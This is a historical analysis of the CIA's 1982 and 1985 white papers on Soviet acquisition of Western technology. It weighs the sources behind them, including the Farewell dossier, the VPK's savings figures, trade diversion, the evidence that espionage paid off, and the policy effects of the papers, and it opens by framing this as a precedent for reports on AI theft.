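# The CIA white papers on Soviet acquisition of Western technology as a precedent for reporting AI theft

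## What were the two reports, and where did their information come from?

In the 1980s the United States government published two unclassified papers on how the Soviet Union obtained Western technology for its weapons. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) produced the first, *Soviet Acquisition of Western Technology*, in April 1982. It had about fifteen pages, three tables and an appendix on what Soviet agencies would probably seek next. The Congressional Research Service's *Technology Transfer and National Security Issues* (1982), an information pack for members of Congress, reprinted it that May. The sequel, *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology: An Update* (1985), came out in September 1985 with no agency's name on it. It was about twice as long as the first paper, even without its annex, which listed several hundred Soviet weapons and pieces of equipment that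 had benefited from Western products. Unlike the first paper, it included statistics that Soviet officials had compiled for their own use.

In 2025 and 2026, American agencies and companies published comparable reports about Chinese organisations and American AI models and chips. How useful the CIA papers are as a guide to these reports depends first on the evidence behind the CIA papers.

### Trade, controls and collectors

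In 1970 the Soviet Union was strong in pure science and rocketry but poor at turning laboratory results into products. Gus Weiss, who worked on technology exports for the National Security Council under Presidents Nixon, Ford and Reagan, described this period in *Duping the Soviets*, an article for a CIA journal. He put the Soviet lag in computers and microelectronics at more than a decade. Détente, the easing of relations that Nixon and Henry Kissinger pursued in the early 1970s, gave Moscow legal ways to narrow the gap through trade, credits, and joint technical commissions whose Soviet members toured American firms. Intelligence officers joined the Soviet delegations. Weiss wrote that they made up about a third of one 100-member agricultural delegation, and that a guest at Boeing put adhesive on his shoes to pick up metal samples.

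COCOM, the Coordinating Committee that the allies formed in 1949, set the Western limits on this trade. Its fifteen members in 1982 were Japan and fourteen NATO countries, including the United States and Canada. They kept a common list of goods that nobody was to sell to the Soviet bloc without approval, and each member could veto another's request for an exception. The hard decisions were about dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military applications. The 1982 report gives the example of the Kama truck plant, which the Soviets equipped over seven years with more than $1.5 billion worth of legally bought American and European machinery. Soviet forces were soon using the plant's trucks in Afghanistan.

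The KGB, the civilian intelligence service, and the GRU, which belonged to the military General Staff, did most of the secret collecting. In 1970 the KGB gained a science and technology unit, Directorate T, whose officers abroad were known as Line X. The Military Industrial Commission (VPK), made up of the top executives of the defence ministries, oversaw the collecting.

The 1985 update explains how the VPK turned requests for Western technology into collection assignments. Design bureaus in twelve industries asked for particular Western documents or pieces of hardware. The VPK compiled the requests into lists of "requirements" and assigned each one to one or more collectors, often with a priority code and a budget. One requirement from the mid-1970s was for the KGB to obtain technical documents on three models of the IBM 370 computer for the Ministry of the Radio Industry. The ministries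 evaluated what they received, and the VPK put the totals into an annual report for the head of the Soviet government and the Central Committee of the Communist Party. The update's statistics evidently come from these annual reports.

### From a secret answer to a public exhibit

The 1982 report grew out of questions from the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, which wanted to know how large technology losses were, what the intelligence agencies were doing about them, and what would help. In October 1981 William Casey, the Director of Central Intelligence, replied by sending the committee the CIA's *Summary Report on Technology Transfer to Communist Countries* (1981), classified Secret. The CIA prepared it with the Defense Intelligence Agency, the FBI, the National Security Agency, the Department of Energy and two bodies under Casey's direction. The *Summary Report* already named the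 VPK as the channel through which the defence ministries made their needs known.

The CIA also acknowledged in the reports that its intelligence on what the Soviets did with Western equipment was limited, and that direct military applications were hard to confirm. It had not yet been able to assess the implications of many known acquisitions. The copy it released in 2007 has deletions, including some where the text begins to discuss informants.

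A second secret CIA paper, *Soviet Acquisitions of Western Technology and Its National Security Implications*, followed on 23 February 1982. It repeats several sentences from the October paper word for word, and the public report mostly keeps the February paper's order and wording, so each version clearly drew on the one before. An undated, unclassified CIA paper, *Soviet Acquisitions of Western Technology and Projected Soviet Technological Needs*, may be an intermediate draft, but that is a guess from its title and subject.

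Admiral B. R. Inman, then the CIA's deputy director, sent the public version to members of Congress in April 1982. He enclosed a copy in a letter to Senator Sam Nunn for Nunn's coming hearings (Inman, 1982, *Letter to Sam Nunn from B. R. Inman*). He also sent copies to Senator William Roth and Representative Albert Gore, and told Gore that it was the unclassified version of an Intelligence Community paper. The Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations made it Exhibit No. 1 at hearings on 4, 5, 6, 11 and 12 May, which is presumably why the 1985 update gives May as the date Congress received it.

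The largest cut between February and April concerned the VPK. In the secret paper, the CIA named it as the source of central direction and explained how it set priorities. In the public report, the CIA referred only to a national programme "approved at the highest party and governmental levels".

The public report also omits individual operations. In one, an agent at an American firm's overseas subsidiary supplied nearly $25 million worth of embargoed equipment. In another, Soviet trade organisations illegally obtained equipment from a California firm to fix a memory problem in the computers of Moscow's missile defence. In a third, American riveting machinery, sold on assurances of commercial use, went into a plant that built MiG fighters. The February paper names Japan and Sweden as the sellers of two floating drydocks that the Soviet navy took over, while the April report identifies the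 seller only as "the West". The CIA also dropped a defector's remark that his East European service seldom had to recruit American scientists because they were so talkative, along with most of the policy advice, including a complaint that NATO had no combined industrial security effort.

The public report added an appendix and a full account of William Bell, a radar engineer who had sold secrets to a Polish intelligence officer for $110,000. The February paper mentions Bell but does not name him.

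No document explains the individual cuts. The mentions of agents seem to have been cut to protect sources, and those of Japan and Sweden for diplomatic reasons. The reason for cutting the VPK is less clear. Its name appeared in two papers classified no higher than Secret, so it can hardly have been among the government's most closely held facts, but an unusual amount of public detail about the VPK could have alerted Moscow to a leak.

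### Farewell

A very large leak came from Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB officer and engineer who had served in Paris from 1965 to 1970 and then returned to Directorate T in Moscow. There he evaluated what Line X sent home, so he could see the whole programme. In 1980 he contacted Jacques Prévost, a senior employee of the French electronics firm Thomson-CSF who had once helped him cover up a drunken car accident, and offered to spy for the Direction de la Surveillance du Territoire (DST).

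The DST was an odd choice, since it was a domestic counter-espionage service with little ability to run an agent in Moscow. Oleson's *Farewell Dossier* (2024) attributes the choice to Vetrov's belief that the KGB had penetrated France's foreign intelligence service. The DST made do with a French businessman and later a military attaché, whose wife exchanged shopping baskets with Vetrov in a Moscow market. Vetrov did not ask for money or a new life in the West. The handovers began in March 1981, according to *Farewell* (2021), an article from AASSDN, a French association of intelligence veterans. The French gave him the code name Farewell.

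François Mitterrand became president of France that May. In July, he told Ronald Reagan about the source in a private meeting at the Ottawa summit, and the material then went through Vice President Bush to the CIA. Weiss, who read it, counted 4,000 documents, while Oleson gives the figure as 4,000 pages. The material included a list of the Soviet organisations that collected scientific information and Directorate T's own summaries of its goals, achievements and unfilled objectives. It also identified more than 200 Line X officers and contained over 100 leads to people those officers had recruited. Western governments later used this information for expulsions and a deception operation.

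So Washington had the Farewell dossier before the CIA finished any version of the 1982 report. Going by the dates, the dossier could have shaped the report, and it may well have made the CIA more confident that the programme was centrally run. But the October paper admits that little was known about Soviet use of the technology. That is hard to reconcile with the CIA having Directorate T's evaluations, though the paper's writers may not have seen them or been able to use them. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the Secrets Moved East* (1997) describes the files as blue-bordered documents in the CIA library, code-named "Kudo", classified well above top secret and open to only a handful of officials.

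The public 1982 report attributes its inside information to a former East European intelligence officer and a former Soviet one. Neither description fits Vetrov, who was still a serving officer as far as anyone in Washington knew. Agencies do disguise their sources, but the report appears to rest on defectors, court cases, trade records and engineers' comparisons of Soviet weapons with Western ones.

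### Who tied the update to Farewell

In the 1985 update, the government promised much more detail than it could reveal before, but said almost nothing about where the detail came from: "This information was obtained directly by the United States and Allied countries."

The New York Times' *U.S. Says Soviet Copies Some* (1985), published on 19 September, the day after the release, attributed the paper's information largely to internal Soviet documents. American press coverage the following week traced those documents to a KGB agent who had supplied French intelligence, which seems to be the earliest published link. Thierry Wolton's book *The KGB in France* revealed the agent's code name, Farewell, in January 1986. *Farewell's tips unmasked Soviet agent*, a New York Times story carried by the New Zealand agency NZPA, noted that nobody could verify Wolton's details. It also reported that Western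 officials in Paris had confirmed that France held important information on Soviet technological spying and was sharing it with its allies.

Later accounts are more explicit, but they are not much stronger as evidence. Weiss confirmed the dossier's existence and contents but did not mention the 1985 update. Air & Space Forces Magazine attributed the update's best-known figures to papers that Vetrov stole or photocopied, and it interviewed former officials who had worked with his files. But the same article also quotes the update, calling it "one government report", so the article's figures could have come from the update and been attributed to Vetrov afterwards.

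Better evidence had appeared in France five months before the update. The Washington Post's *Soviets Angry at French Leak* (1985) describes Soviet documents that the newspaper Le Monde and the television channel TF1 had just made public. The main one was a VPK report on the aviation industry for 1979. It gave the number of technical samples and documents that Soviet collectors had acquired, how many of each the industry had used, and the rubles saved. The 1985 update describes the VPK's annual reports as containing totals of this kind. The Soviet embassy in Paris called the documents fraudulent.

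It is well documented that France had a KGB source with access to such papers, shared his material with Washington, and had a VPK report of the right type. It is an inference that the update's VPK statistics came from Vetrov's copies. This is very likely for the late 1970s, the years the published French document covers. It is less certain for the early 1980s figures and for the chapter on trade diversion, the routing of controlled goods to forbidden buyers, because the government credited its own collection and that of "Allied countries" in the plural. None of these accounts matches a particular table in the update to a particular Farewell document.

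### Why the government could say more in 1985

By September 1985 Vetrov had supplied nothing for about three years. Accounts of what happened to him conflict, but in all of them there was no longer a working agent to protect. Two American accounts agree that he stabbed a man to death and wounded a woman in Moscow, and that the KGB discovered his espionage afterwards. Weiss dates the stabbing to about January 1982 and the execution to 1983. Air & Space Forces Magazine dates the stabbing to November 1982 and reports that Vetrov was already serving a murder sentence in Irkutsk when the KGB discovered his espionage in autumn 1983. The French defence ministry's library record for Ferrant (2015), a book on the affair, gives Vetrov's year of death as 1985.

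There was also little left to keep secret. In December 1983 the semi-official journal *Défense nationale* published an account of how the Soviet Union organised its technological espionage. Wolton identified the writer as the intelligence officer who handled Farewell, and said the account drew on the dossier. Further disclosures followed in Le Monde and on TF1. The KGB had access to all this and already knew about Vetrov. The government never gave its reasons for the fuller disclosure, but in January 1986 NZPA quoted a Western official who expected the French services to reveal more now that their source was no longer active, and the same reasoning would have applied in Washington.

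It is still unclear who approved the French leak of 1985. Analysts told The Washington Post that it seemed to reflect a high-level government decision. CF2R (2009), a French intelligence research centre, reports that Mitterrand was furious at the journalist Edwy Plenel and believed the whole affair was an American manipulation to keep France anchored in NATO, which is hard to reconcile with the analysts' view. If Mitterrand had been right, the dossier would be worthless as evidence about the Soviet Union. Weiss called the suspicion mistaken, and the KGB's execution of Vetrov is strong evidence against it.

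### Whose paper was the update?

Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger released the update on 18 September 1985, and newspapers attributed it to the Pentagon. In a memorandum on 21 October, a Pentagon security official told the Defense Technical Information Center, which catalogues such papers, that it could list the Office of the Secretary of Defense as the originator, and library records have done so since.

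Robert Gates, who ran the CIA's analysis as deputy director for intelligence, had mailed copies of the update on the day of release to a writer, a Heritage Foundation analyst and a Senate aide. His covering letters, which the CIA kept closed until 2011, told each of them that the organisation that prepared it was not identified, but that "you may find the graphics and style familiar" (Gates, 1985, *Letter to (Sanitized) from Robert M. Gates*). This is a strong hint but not a formal statement of authorship, and the Pentagon may have contributed material of its own. The most likely reading is that CIA analysts wrote the update and the Defense Department published it.

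## What did the reports say was taken, and how sound are the figures?

In the 1982 report, the CIA argued mostly from examples and gave few totals. Its central claim was that Western technology had let the Soviet Union build better weapons sooner and save hundreds of millions of dollars on research.

One example was the Soviet Union's legal purchase, in the 1970s, of American machines that could grind small, very precise ball bearings in volume. The gyroscopes and accelerometers that guide a ballistic missile need such bearings, which Soviet industry still made poorly in the 1960s. The next Soviet intercontinental missiles were markedly more accurate, and the CIA was almost certain that Western technology had sped up the improvement. But it conceded that several other countries sold similar, slower machines, and that a few machines of either kind would have met the missile designers' needs.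 Soviet machines could probably have made the bearings too, though they would have taken longer and an abnormally high share of the bearings would have been rejected. The purchase therefore probably saved time, but refusing the sale would not have kept Soviet missiles inaccurate indefinitely.

The two floating drydocks are a stronger case. The Soviet Union bought them for civilian use, then sent one to its Pacific Fleet in 1978 and the other to its Northern Fleet in 1981. Nothing else in either fleet's area could service the new Kiev-class aircraft carriers, and no Soviet shipyard could have built such a dock without major alterations.

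William Bell's sale of radar secrets was ordinary espionage. The Polish officer who recruited him posed as the vice president of a trading company and first befriended him as a neighbour who shared his interest in sport. Bell, who was short of money, gave him microfilm of more than 20 highly classified reports on systems including the F-15 fighter's radar for finding low-flying aircraft, the radar for the B-1 and Stealth bombers, and the Patriot missile. The CIA predicted that the reports would save the Polish and Soviet governments hundreds of millions of dollars.

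The 1985 update put the Soviet saving from Bell at "several tens of millions of rubles" and about five years of development. At $1.60 to the ruble, the rate the update used for research savings, 50 million rubles would be $80 million. The earlier estimate looks several times too high, although the two are not quite comparable because the earlier one was a forecast and included Poland.

### One requirement, from request to annual report

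The update's best illustration of the VPK system is a memory chip tester made by Xincom, part of the American firm Fairchild. The Ministry of the Electronics Industry requested it in the early 1980s. Soviet officials compared every major project with the best Western technology before approving it for development, which probably encouraged such requests.

The VPK approved the request as a requirement for a sample machine and its documents. It coded the requirement B-1, the category for items that would substantially cut the time and cost of producing new weapons, and set a spending limit of 4.5 million rubles. It then assigned collection to the Ministry of Foreign Trade and the KGB. Requirements also named the Western firm, and sometimes the person, that had the item.

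The collectors got the tester, but the government did not disclose which of them succeeded or what it cost. The State Committee for Science and Technology processed incoming material centrally and monitored how well the defence industries absorbed it. Soviet engineers copied the tester's design concepts to develop their own, saving several hundred man-years of work. After the ministry evaluated them, results like this went into the VPK's annual report, and the collectors' headquarters received copies.

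On a rough calculation, the labour saving alone does not show that the tester brought a large profit. Elsewhere in the update, the government equates almost half a billion rubles of savings with over 100,000 man-years, or a little under 5,000 rubles per man-year. At that rate, several hundred man-years would be worth perhaps 1.5 to 4.5 million rubles, which is no more than the VPK was prepared to spend on the tester. The actual price may have been much lower, and the ministry also wanted more testers for its production lines.

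### What the totals count

Between 1976 and 1980, Soviet collectors fully satisfied more than 3,500 requirements. The government expected the total for 1981–85 to exceed 5,000. Each year, collectors fully or partly satisfied about a third of the requirements on the list.

The National Academies' *Evidence on the Technology Transfer Problem* (1987) gives a higher success rate, 50 percent for 1976–80. An expert panel that reviewed intelligence on Soviet collection produced the paper, which states outright that the update drew on the Farewell papers. The two rates may be compatible, because the VPK kept unmet requirements on its list. An item that took three years to obtain would count as two failures and one success in the annual figures, but as one success in the five-year figure.

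To meet these requirements, the Soviet Union acquired 6,000 to 10,000 pieces of hardware and about 100,000 documents a year. Its military researchers used about half of the hardware and a fifth of the documents.

The government estimated that 90 percent of the 100,000 documents were unclassified, and that only 10 to 20 percent of those were under proprietary, export or other controls. By that estimate, about 10,000 documents were classified and 72,000 to 81,000 were open to anyone. NASA documents and studies by its contractors were the most important unclassified source on aerospace.

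Soviet officials rated 5 to 10 percent of the satisfied requirements as most significant to military research, which would be about 175 to 350 over the five years. Soviet and East European intelligence services helped satisfy about 90 percent of these, compared with 60 to 70 percent of all satisfied requirements. About 70 percent of the most significant items were probably classified, embargoed or under some other government control. The National Academies panel applied the 70 percent figure to everything the Soviets acquired, which cannot be right if most of the documents were freely available.

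The update's broadest claim is that virtually all Soviet military research projects, more than 5,000 a year, benefited from Western technology in the early 1980s. We can learn little from this about how much any project gained. For several thousand projects a year, the benefit was a higher "technical level". More than a thousand skipped or shortened a phase of research, several hundred were new projects, and about a hundred changed their technical approach. The government considered the last two groups the most significant, but they made up only about a tenth of the total.

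The number of requirements is also a doubtful measure of Soviet need. It grew by about 15 percent a year, which the US government took as a sign of continuing dependence on the West and of growing success. But design bureaus probably had little financial reason to limit their requests, because the VPK paid for its acquisitions from a national fund. The economist Philip Hanson, who had access to the contents of Soviet espionage files in the mid-1980s, described a similar incentive in legal imports. Hanson explains in *The Soviet Union's acquisition of Western technology after Stalin* that a Soviet enterprise did not have to worry about the price of a foreign machine once it was in the plan, because the plan also supplied the funds.

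### How much money did it save?

According to the update, Soviet officials estimated that documents on the American F-18 fighter had saved their aviation and radar industries five years and 35 million rubles ($55 million) in developing radars for Soviet fighters. The US government called this one of the most successful individual exploitations of Western technology ever.

Reported savings across all industries came to 1.4 billion rubles over 1976–80, including about 400 million in 1980. The US government warned that these figures "may be biased", since Soviet managers tended to inflate savings to enhance their own role, but judged them conservative on the whole. The figures left out capital costs and covered only some of the acquisitions. They also included only one year of the 20 million rubles saved annually by using Western fibreglass technology in submarine air tanks.

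The ministries may still have exaggerated the savings they did report. The National Academies panel cautioned that officials may have wanted to impress their superiors, and the CIA's *The Farewell Dossier* describes Soviet cost accounting as "hopelessly inadequate" even in the defence sector. There is no good evidence on whether the incentive to exaggerate raised the total more than the omissions lowered it.

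The reported savings are hard to compare with the VPK's budget because the US government converted the two into dollars at different rates. The VPK reserved about half a billion rubles a year for buying Western hardware and documents, or about 2.5 billion over five years. The government converted this fund at about $2.80 to the ruble and the savings at about $1.60. It labelled the first a purchasing-power equivalent and the second the dollar cost of equivalent research, but did not explain why the rates differed so much. The National Academies panel cites a third official rate for 1980, $1.47.

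| 1976–80 | Rubles | Dollars at the update's rates | Dollars at $1.47 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved for purchases | 2.5 billion | $7.0 billion | $3.7 billion |
| Reported as saved | 1.4 billion | $2.2 billion | $2.1 billion |

Nobody can calculate a reliable profit for the programme from the published numbers. The VPK reserved more money than the programme reportedly saved, but it did not spend all of it, and the update contains no figure for actual spending. As an illustration, if spending had followed the one-third success rate, it would have been about 830 million rubles, well below the reported savings. The savings also exclude the value of having a better weapon.

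The press soon muddled the figures. Two days after the release, *Pentagon sheds light on how West's technology ends up in Soviet weapons* (Grier, 1985) reported the annual fund of 500 million rubles as the annual saving and valued it at $1.4 billion, though it quoted a congressional source who warned that the true dollar value might be much less. *Soviet Radar Allegedly Stolen From U.S.* (Weisskopf, 1985) got the F-18 figures right but attributed the saving to work on countermeasures against American aircraft.

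*Moscow's Technology Parasites*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, cites much larger estimates, presented to Congress, that technology transfer had saved Moscow far more than $100 billion in military research and development. At the update's figure of $640 million for 1980, saving that much would take more than 150 years. The update doesn't count all the savings, but the omissions seem unlikely to explain such a large gap.

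### The trade diversion programme

The VPK mostly wanted single items to study and copy. A second programme, apparently administered separately, obtained equipment in bulk for use on production lines. The Ministry of Foreign Trade and the intelligence services ran it. Computers and chip-making equipment made up nearly half of the diversions that Western governments detected.

According to the update, in one year in the early 1970s the Soviets illegally acquired 30 crystal pullers, which grow the silicon crystals used for chips, and 99 diffusion furnaces, which alter the silicon's electrical properties. By the early 1980s they had obtained more than 2,500 major pieces of Western chip-making equipment. That total includes machines that were not under export controls, so it is not a count of thefts.

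Western traders did much of the buying and shipping for a fee or commission. They often agreed their contracts in Moscow, where Western police could not reach them, and the Soviets usually paid by letter of credit. They set up front companies, bought the equipment and shipped it under false descriptions or to a false end user. Some also installed and serviced the machines. The traders cared little whether their customer was a trade official or a spy, and they were not themselves intelligence agents in the usual sense.

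One of these traders, a West German named Richard Mueller, at one time had more than 75 firms in Western Europe and the United States. Between 1978 and 1983 he delivered computers and chip-making equipment worth at least several tens of millions of dollars. In late 1983 he tried to send the Soviets seven VAX computers, made by the American firm Digital Equipment Corporation and useful for designing chips. His front companies in South Africa and West Germany had bought them in the United States. Swedish and West German authorities seized much of the shipment, but the National Academies panel reported that some of the equipment got through. Mueller was still wanted in West Germany and the United States in 1987.

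The US government had identified more than 300 firms in over 30 countries that took part in diversions. It thought the diversion programme was probably worth far more than the VPK's, and valued it at "perhaps billions of dollars" over two decades. These estimates are weaker than the VPK statistics because the government published no Soviet totals for diversion, and a list of known cases cannot show how many went undetected.

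### Did the technology help?

The update gives examples of years saved, but it also says that the basic time for fielding advanced Soviet weapons "remains about the same". The government believed the Soviets had gained more sophisticated weapons and resources for additional projects, rather than earlier deployment. It also thought Soviet industry was weakest at getting advanced devices into mass production, a problem that saving five years in radar research would not solve.

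Copying gave the Soviets usable products. Their Ryad computers followed the architecture of IBM's 360 and 370 series, and their KR580IK80A microprocessor was a modified Intel 8080A. Copies of Texas Instruments chips had been in Soviet weapons since the mid-1970s. The US government claimed that acquired equipment was largely responsible for cutting the Western lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years.

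The National Academies panel, however, put the Soviet Union five to ten years behind the West in most dual-use technology and found no sign that the gap was closing. This is an average across many fields, so it does not directly refute the claim about microelectronics. The panel also suspected that reliance on outdated Western equipment had preserved or even widened the Soviet lag, particularly in computer science. It was not convinced by the methods or conclusions of a 1985 study, commissioned by the Defense Department, of what the Soviets gained from Western technology.

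The panel mainly argued that a device reveals little about how to manufacture it. American firms needed considerable time to reproduce their own products at foreign subsidiaries, even with every process detail and all the right equipment. *Selling the Russians the Rope?* (Gustafson, 1981), a study for the RAND research organisation, had also emphasised the difference between transferring hardware and transferring expertise. The update similarly forecast that, as Western chip designs became more complex, copying each one would take longer and the Soviets would fall further behind.

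Machines that make other machines or parts were an important exception. The panel called these "keystone equipment" and gave the bearing grinders as an example, because even a few could support large-scale production. A later diversion fits this pattern. In the early 1980s, Japanese and Norwegian companies supplied computer controls for machine tools, which helped make Soviet submarines quieter, according to Galeev and Sastry's *The Cold War History of Export Controls*.

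Galeev and Sastry also found evidence in Soviet archives that the system was much less orderly than the VPK's lists suggest. Ministries asked several intelligence agencies for the same Western computers, and Soviet organisations wasted some of the collection effort by outbidding one another. A truck factory, military plants, the state tourism company and the Soviet Olympic Committee all pursued the same IBM computer.

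The best statistical evidence on whether stolen technology helps comes from East Germany, where a database of the foreign intelligence service survived the fall of the Berlin Wall. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2017) used its records of 189,725 pieces of information that informants supplied between 1970 and 1989. The study matched the keywords on each record to industries and tested whether industries that received more information went on to catch up with their West German counterparts in total factor productivity, which is the output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain.

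An increase of one standard deviation in the flow of information from informants narrowed the productivity gap between East and West Germany by 6.9 percentage points, measured in logarithms, after allowing for research spending and the initial gap. East Germany may have sent its spies to industries that were about to improve anyway, so Glitz and Meyersson looked separately at information from informants who were already in place at the start of the period, and at what happened when informants suddenly stopped reporting. Both methods gave somewhat larger effects. East German espionage also had no apparent effect on the gap between West Germany and other developed economies, as one would expect if the results were not a coincidence.

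The size of the overall benefit is less certain. The 2017 working paper reports that the average productivity gap between West and East Germany was 189 percent in 1989 and would have been 6.3 percentage points larger without espionage. East Germany's productivity relative to West Germany's would then have been only about 2 or 3 percent lower. The published version, *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson 2020), puts that reduction at 13.3 percent. Because the estimate changed so much between versions, it evidently depends a great deal on the method.

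Both versions attribute the gains mainly to a small number of high-quality pieces of information. This fits the VPK's judgement that only 5 to 10 percent of satisfied requirements were most significant, and is another reason not to measure the damage by counting documents. The 2017 paper also found that espionage tended to displace East Germany's own research. In electronics, West Germany's lead was 416 percent, and would have been 562 percent without espionage.

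Glitz and Meyersson regard the East German programme as a success, but the historian Kristie Macrakis, whose work they discuss, concluded from the East German files that it ultimately failed, because secrecy obstructed good science and theft drew resources away from innovation. The disagreement is partly about what to compare East Germany with. It did better than it would have done without the stolen information, but remained far behind West Germany. The Soviet Union may have gained more or less than East Germany did, since the VPK was trying to improve weapons and Glitz and Meyersson measured industrial productivity.

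## What changed after the reports appeared, and did they cause it?

In the 1985 update, the government claimed that identifying the Soviet programme in 1982 had led the West to make greater efforts in counterintelligence and export control. Western efforts did increase in these years, but some began before the CIA published anything, and others followed from intelligence that the public never saw.

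| Date | Event | Could a public report have caused it? |
|---|---|---|
| October 1981 | US Customs begins Operation Exodus | No |
| May 1982 | Senate hearings | No, but they used the first report |
| November 1982 | Senate subcommittee's report | In part |
| November 1982 | Allies agree to monitor high-technology trade more closely | Possibly the first |
| 1983 | Governments expel well over 100 Soviet officials | Unlikely |
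| By September 1985 | COCOM adds items to its control list | Possibly the first |
| July 1985 | Congress amends the Export Administration Act | Possibly the first, not the second |
| September 1985 | Directive on open research | Unlikely |
| 1987–88 | Response to the Toshiba-Kongsberg sale | Unlikely |

### What was already under way

Two US agencies expanded their enforcement in 1981, before the CIA published its first report in April 1982. The Christian Science Monitor's *US agencies vie in curbing exports*, published in May 1982, said the Customs Service had started Operation Exodus, a programme to stop illegal exports of technology, in October 1981. It also described tighter inspections at 22 ports. The Los Angeles Times' *The Untouchables* reported that the Commerce Department expanded its enforcement in 1981 too.

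Exodus may have grown out of export restrictions that began under President Carter, though the Farewell dossier, which Reagan learned of in July 1981, could also have prompted it. Carter had cancelled computer sales to the Soviet Union after the invasion of Afghanistan. In September 1980 his administration announced a working group, under the Justice Department, to improve compliance with the export laws, and by October a senior Customs official was writing to its chairman. The announcement and the official's correspondence are exhibits in the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Transfer of United States High Technology to the Soviet Union* (1982), the record of the May hearings.

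The CIA report did not prompt the hearings either. Senator Nunn said at the opening session that his staff had been working on the problem for about 15 months, so they had started around February 1981. If anything, congressional interest helped produce the report.

### What Congress did with the first report

The report gave the senators official evidence they could quote in public. Other agencies borrowed from it too. Edward O'Malley, who ran the FBI's intelligence division, repeated several of its passages almost word for word in his testimony, including those on trade shows and declassified documents. Those parts of his testimony were therefore not independent confirmation by a second agency.

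O'Malley added some material of his own. In 1979 two men from the Soviet embassy, dressed in jeans, visited the public library in Ely, Nevada, and paid $47 to copy a 300-page environmental study of the American nuclear test site. He also described a programme, about four years old, in which FBI agents warned companies with classified contracts about foreign intelligence services. The FBI had identified 11,000 such companies and visited 6,000 of them. The agents told each company which of its technologies the Soviets wanted, so the companies they visited probably learned little from the CIA report. The report may have been more useful to companies without classified contracts, which the programme did not cover.

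The clearest effect of the CIA study's publication was the subcommittee's own report in November 1982. *Stolen U.S. Technology Boosts Soviet Strength, Report Says* (Morgan, 1982) described that report as based on the declassified study and on testimony from the hearings. The subcommittee accused the Commerce Department of slipshod enforcement and urged intelligence and law enforcement agencies to be more aggressive. The criticism of Commerce presumably came from the staff's own investigation, because the CIA had removed most of the policy advice from its public version.

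The subcommittee also blamed the intelligence agencies for failing to work out what the Kremlin wanted, according to The Washington Times' *Report Says U.S. Invites Tech Piracy* (1982). By then the CIA had held Directorate T's list of unfilled objectives for about a year. The Senate staff either did not know this or could not say so, because of the secrecy that protected Vetrov. As a result, Congress criticised an intelligence failure that the CIA had at least partly repaired.

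### The expulsions of 1983

Governments expelled unusually many Soviet officials in 1983, though the counts differ. The update gives 141 from 25 countries. The State Department counted 147, including only diplomats expelled for spying, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *News In Brief* (1984). Riehle (2023), in *Soviet and Russian Diplomatic Expulsions*, counted more than 200 from 26 countries. According to *Expulsion of Soviet Representatives from Foreign Countries, 1970-81*, governments expelled only 27 in 1981 but 116 in 1980, when Pakistan expelled 100 of the 116.

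Many of the expulsions in 1983 had nothing to do with technology. Riehle attributes Grenada's expulsions to a change of regime and lists Bangladesh's among those that followed accusations of political interference.

The French case is the most relevant. On 5 April France expelled 47 Soviet diplomats, journalists and commercial staff. Mitterrand had received an Interior Ministry report on Soviet spying more than three months earlier, according to Time's *France humiliates Moscow by expelling 47 Soviet officials*. Libération then published a French counter-espionage report naming 30 Soviet agents in France. The Christian Science Monitor's *French patience snapped by Soviet snooping on high-tech industries and military bases* reported that the service had drafted it in 1980 and updated it regularly. Vetrov, the source known as Farewell, did not begin supplying documents until March 1981, so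 the French must have known many of the names without his list of Line X officers. His material may have done more to persuade Mitterrand to act on the names than to supply them.

Weiss gives most of the credit to secret briefings. Casey sent his deputy to Europe to warn NATO governments and their intelligence services about Line X. By Weiss's account, the allies then expelled or otherwise compromised some 200 Soviet officers, along with the people who supplied them, and Line X's operations in Europe collapsed. His figure covers more than expulsions, and he was not a neutral judge, because he had helped plan the American response to Farewell. A collapse is also hard to reconcile with the 1985 update, which still described KGB and GRU operations as highly effective and estimated that Directorate T had nearly 300 officers abroad.

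Weiss is a better witness on White House policy, which he saw first-hand. He wrote that National Security Decision Directive 75, Reagan's January 1983 statement of policy towards the Soviet Union, emphasised preventing the loss of technology because of Farewell's reports. The CIA also set up a Technology Transfer Intelligence Center after receiving the dossier. Secret intelligence therefore had a documented influence on policy before the government published any of the VPK's figures.

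### Flawed technology and a disputed explosion

The dossier also made a deception operation possible. Weiss wrote that he met Casey in January 1982 and proposed that American intelligence supply the products on Line X's shopping list, altered to seem genuine on arrival and fail later. Weiss thought the plan would help the United States even if the KGB discovered it, because Soviet officials would then start to distrust everything Line X had collected.

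According to Weiss, the CIA, the Defense Department and the FBI carried out the plan with help from American companies. Altered computer chips ended up in Soviet military equipment, flawed turbines were installed on a gas pipeline, and defective plans disrupted chemical plants and a tractor factory. The Pentagon supplied misleading information on stealth aircraft and space defence. Weiss wrote that the Soviets never detected the operation.

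He also wrote that the Soviet space shuttle was a rejected NASA design. In the update, the government had presented the shuttle as a Soviet success and said that NASA documents had saved years of research on it. Both statements could be true if the rejected design was still useful, but the difference is a reason for caution about the VPK's reports. They recorded what Soviet ministries believed they had gained, and the ministries would not have known about hidden faults.

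The operation may also help explain why the CIA removed the VPK from the public report that April, because too much detail could have made Soviet officials suspicious of new deliveries. This is a guess based on the dates.

The best-known and least certain story about the operation comes from Thomas Reed, who served on the National Security Council staff. He claimed in a 2004 memoir that the CIA had planted faulty software that caused a huge explosion on a Siberian gas pipeline. The Moscow Times' *CIA Sabotage 'Helped Crush Soviet Economy'* reported his claim that Reagan approved the plan in January 1982. Weiss's article mentions flawed turbines on a pipeline but no explosion.

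Vasily Pchelintsev, who headed the KGB office in the Tyumen region in 1982, called Reed's story rubbish in The Moscow Times' *KGB Veteran Denies CIA Caused '82 Blast*. He remembered one explosion, near Tobolsk that April, and said a government commission had blamed bad construction. Builders had laid a pipe in marshland without weights to hold it down or a bend to absorb changes in temperature. It rose out of the ground on a warm day, then shrank and snapped in the overnight cold, and the fire spread to a second pipeline 12 metres away. Nobody was hurt, and workers rebuilt the damaged sections in a day.

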